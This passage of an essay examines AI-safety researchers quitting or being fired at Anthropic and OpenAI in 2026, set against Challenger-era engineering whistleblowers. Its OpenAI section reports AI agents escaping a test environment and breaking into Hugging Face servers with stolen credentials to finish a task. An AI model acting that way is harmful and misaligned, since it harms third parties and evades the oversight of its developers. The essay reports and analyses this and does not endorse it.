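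The post had more than 115 million views by the next day. As Lichtenberg (2026) points out in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, people who left earlier had said much the same thing to far less effect. Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, thinks the difference lay in the audience, which recent AI breakthroughs and accidents had made more receptive. That seems right, and it means that outsiders can't judge the size of the danger from the size of the reaction. The reaction does show that not everyone who resigns becomes Eric Rubin's "One Day Wonder". Public attention to AI risk rose sharply over the following days, and Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye*, report that calls for a slowdown from the companies' own chief executives raised it further.

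Mrinank Sharma's resignation seven months earlier had been much harder to interpret. He led Anthropic's safeguards research team, so he was better placed than most to know about weaknesses in the company's protections. But in his letter, which Business Today called cryptic, he warned of interconnected crises in the world and drew on the poets Rainer Maria Rilke and William Stafford. He didn't say what he had seen at the company, so his access was of little use to outsiders.

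Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team at the end of August and was about to join METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) calls for companies to disclose how fast their models are improving, report accidents and near misses, and let independent assessors check their safety plans. He thinks a company could lose control of its models without the public ever knowing. If so, it would be dangerous for outsiders to take insiders' silence as reassurance, though organisations like METR might make it unnecessary to rely on that silence.

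Benton probably decided to leave independently of Coxon and had meant to explain his decision at some point, but Coxon's resignation prompted him to write when he did. An outsider counting public statements would see a sudden rise in alarm at Anthropic, though part of the increase came from people becoming more willing to speak.

Zarkesh left at about the same time as Benton but did not publish his letter until 26 November. He had joined in October 2024 and no longer felt confident that the world was better off because Anthropic existed. He thinks the belief that Anthropic is more responsible than its rivals can justify almost any compromise that keeps it ahead. He cites the company's removal of its commitment to unilaterally pause development under certain conditions as an example. He also thinks the belief gives staff a reason to keep thinking badly of OpenAI, because racing competitors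 is harder to defend if they are not so bad.

This is a useful warning about the insider's argument, which depends on somebody worse being ready to take over. Yet he credits his old employer with bringing in outside evaluators, delaying its next large training run and moving many researchers from capabilities to safety. The policy change he criticises was public, so outsiders can judge it without having to decide whether to trust him.

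Zarkesh's conviction grew after he left, during hundreds of conversations with people at other companies, in AI safety and in the media. He believes he could see his own motivated reasoning only from outside the company. That may be true, but the people he talked to had opinions too, and they may have influenced him as his old colleagues once did. Boisjoly's view of Thiokol's managers also hardened after he left. A letter written on the day Zarkesh resigned would have been better evidence of why he left.

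The eight people in the *New York Magazine* interviews had more varied motives. Some feared losing control of the technology, some objected to military work, and some thought they could study unemployment better elsewhere. According to 不懂经, they had known about the dangers when they joined but later lost trust in the people in charge. Staff complained of leaders who listened attentively, promised to change and then did nothing. That resembles the pattern in the restaurant study.

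### Agreeing in public and staying

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), replied to Coxon's post the next day. "Jacob is correct here," he wrote, adding that he put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade above 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to get one.

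Samuel Marks, another Anthropic team leader, also backed much of what Coxon had said, stressing that he spoke for himself. He wrote that more senior employees were more worried, and that companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. He said researchers could nudge a model towards better behaviour but had no reliable way to align it.

Hubinger, writing under his own name, contradicted any reassuring account of his employer's progress seven weeks before the company filed to sell shares to the public. No engineer at Thiokol could have done this safely in 1985, since Boisjoly and Ebeling wanted anonymity even after the disaster. For an outsider, Hubinger's post was at least as informative as Coxon's resignation, because he knew the safety work better and said specifically that the plan did not exist.

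It also gives outsiders less reason to infer that employees who stay disagree with those who leave. If only Coxon had spoken, readers might have assumed that the employees who stayed disagreed with him. Benton, whom Hubinger used to manage, vouches for his sincerity and says that many former colleagues are terrified of what they are building. They feel that less conscientious people will replace them if they stop, but that they may take part in an enormous harm if they continue.

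Hubinger runs the same risk of domestication as the officials who doubted the Vietnam War, because a company can be proud of employing someone so frank and still carry on as before. Outsiders can't tell whether this has happened to him. They could judge better if they knew of a decision that Anthropic changed because of him, or one that he refused to support.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang around the beginning of October. The dismissals followed an incident that the company revealed in July, in which a swarm of its AI agents escaped from a testing environment. The agents used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, to get information they needed for a task. OpenAI asked METR to investigate. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing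 of safety team members* that Korbak and Balesni worked on OpenAI's own investigation and that Korbak was METR's technical contact. Wang was a programme manager on the safety team.

The three gave different accounts of losing their jobs. Korbak said the company told him, but only verbally, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said she was told the reason was that she had looked at an executive's e-mail. By her account, the company had given her access for recruiting, and she had asked IT to remove it when she no longer needed it. Balesni believed all three had lost their jobs for putting safety before OpenAI's near-term interests.

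In a joint letter on 8 October, they denied leaking to a news site that had reported concerns about monitoring OpenAI's latest model, Astra. They urged the company to preserve its ability to monitor its models and to keep its promise to give outside assessors access. They also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify giving METR less access.

OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three safety researchers it fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct but did not disclose the details. Employers often have legal reasons for saying little about former staff, but a company that had used minor breaches to get rid of people it found inconvenient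 would also say what OpenAI said.

The public evidence does not settle which account is right. Either a single investigation that found three unrelated breaches or a search for pretexts could explain why the stated reasons differ so much. It would help to know whether OpenAI had disciplined other employees who handled information in the same way, and whether METR had less access to the company afterwards.

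Coxon resigned because of his own judgement of the danger, but these three were dismissed and might never have left by choice. So it would be wrong to count them among people who quit over safety, though an outsider might reasonably consider their dismissals when judging how the company treats people like them.

Even if OpenAI was entirely justified, the dismissals may also make later silence from employees less reassuring. The three researchers say colleagues are now afraid to speak. Suppose a company's staff used to fit the "cheap" row of the table, where public warnings are 60% likely if there is a problem and 30% likely if there isn't. A year without warnings would then lower an outsider's estimate of the chance of a problem from 20% to 12.5%. If fear of dismissal moves staff to the "costly" row, the same quiet year lowers it only to about 19%. So a company that wants its employees' silence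 to reassure the public has to make it safe for them to speak.

### Yoshua Bengio's call to leave

On the day the three researchers published their letter, Yoshua Bengio asked safety-minded staff to quit the frontier companies. Bengio's research helped make modern AI possible, and he addressed the researchers he had trained and those who had learned from his work. In the newsletter Transformer, Bengio (2026) admits that for years he played down the risks because he could not face the idea that his life's work might do harm. He doesn't condemn people who stay, and he accepts that they have far more information and resources to bring about change than the public does.

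He favors leaving because he thinks this influence is achieving too little. He argues that safety work inside the companies isn't slowing the race enough and sometimes conflicts with the main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He rejects the claim that one country or company must win because the others would be worse, since none of them is prepared to build such systems safely. He also doesn't expect governments to regulate in time. He quotes Coxon, who described an "atmosphere of almost resignation" among those who remained, in which people focus on making their own work as safe as they can.

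In the earlier inequality's terms, Bengio thinks that employees overestimate *a*, their influence inside, as Thomson thought officials did. He also offers to reduce *c*, what they lose by leaving. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a Montreal non-profit trying to build AI that is safe by design, and he writes that Canada and Germany have just committed more than $200 million to its work. He is therefore recruiting as well as advising, which gives him an interest in people accepting his argument but doesn't make it wrong.

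Hubinger and Marks set out their position a month before Bengio wrote, but their posts partly answer him. Both concede most of what he says about the danger, and Marks says companies keep going partly because they fear less responsible competitors. Stanciuc interprets the difference between Coxon and Hubinger as a disagreement over whether that reasoning is good enough to justify continuing to work at these companies.

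*Against SURA*, published by the blogger Scott Alexander on 31 October 2026, makes a fuller argument against quitting. SURA is his abbreviation for "stopping unilaterally and raising awareness", and he counts among its tenets that safety-minded employees should quit. He would prefer a decades-long global pause on AI development, but he wants a backup plan in case the world can't agree on one. Under that plan, the most safety-minded companies stay ahead of the others, then agree to pause together for as long as their lead lasts. A six-month lead would give them six months to work on alignment, with help from very advanced AI, before a less careful rival catches up.

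That plan needs good alignment researchers inside the leading companies when the time comes. If they have all left for non-profits, the companies may reach that point with nobody capable of using the six months well. Alexander objects to giving up this chance for little or no increase in the odds of a global pause.

The plan's weakness is that it delays the employee's influence until a future crisis, just as Thomson's officials saved their credibility for a later issue. It works only if the company stops while it is ahead. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the filing that Anthropic won't slow down on its own and that it regards self-improving AI as the core of its business. That is a bad sign for the plan, although Alexander has a joint pause in mind, which Anthropic might still accept. Employees do have one formal power that Thiokol's engineers lacked. On Mowshowitz's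 reading, they and the founders can together overrule the trust that helps govern the company, though employees could not do so against the founders' wishes.

Benton's choice avoids part of this dispute, since METR works on the companies' most advanced systems without being paid to release them. But METR can examine only what the companies agree to show it, whereas the FAA could have demanded evidence from Boeing. In this respect, an evaluator is closer to NASA's safety panel, which could advise and complain. An employee considering a move to an evaluator would want to know what happens when a company refuses access.

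### Where the comparison with aerospace breaks down

Boisjoly warned that one joint could fail in cold weather, whereas Coxon and Bengio object to the direction of a whole industry. Like the three nuclear engineers who left General Electric, they have concerns that no single repair would resolve.

A warning of this kind is also much harder to check. Investigators recovered pieces of Challenger's booster and could see that the joint had failed. Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10% chance of human extinction within a decade allows for an almost 90% chance that humanity survives, so surviving the decade would not show that he was wrong. Outsiders can't check such forecasters' track record on extinction, so they have to judge the reasoning itself.

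Benton notes that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all said publicly that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Thiokol's executives, by contrast, never told the public that their boosters might kill the crew. When company leaders and their critics largely agree about the hazard, a resignation reveals less about whether the hazard exists than about whether the person leaving still trusts the company to handle it.

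AI researchers would also suffer the harm they fear, whereas Thiokol's engineers were safe on the ground. That harm would be close to a pure public evil, since quitting would not protect anyone from it. This should make staying more attractive to people who think they have influence and more frightening to those who suspect they have none.

AI researchers' bargaining power may not last. Coxon feared that humans would lose control of research itself, although according to 不懂经, researchers still have to supply AI with ideas and direction. A booster specialist's knowledge of her joint stayed valuable for as long as the shuttle flew. If AI systems learn to do most of an alignment researcher's job, neither her threat to resign nor a mass resignation will put much pressure on her employer. Researchers who plan to use that threat therefore have a reason to do so sooner than an aerospace engineer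 would.

The comparison holds up better for the OpenAI dispute. The three dismissed researchers were dealing with specific issues: a break-in, a model that was hard to monitor and an assessor's access. An engineer at Boeing would have recognised the situation. METR, a regulator or a court could establish whether claims like these are right without needing a view on superintelligence.
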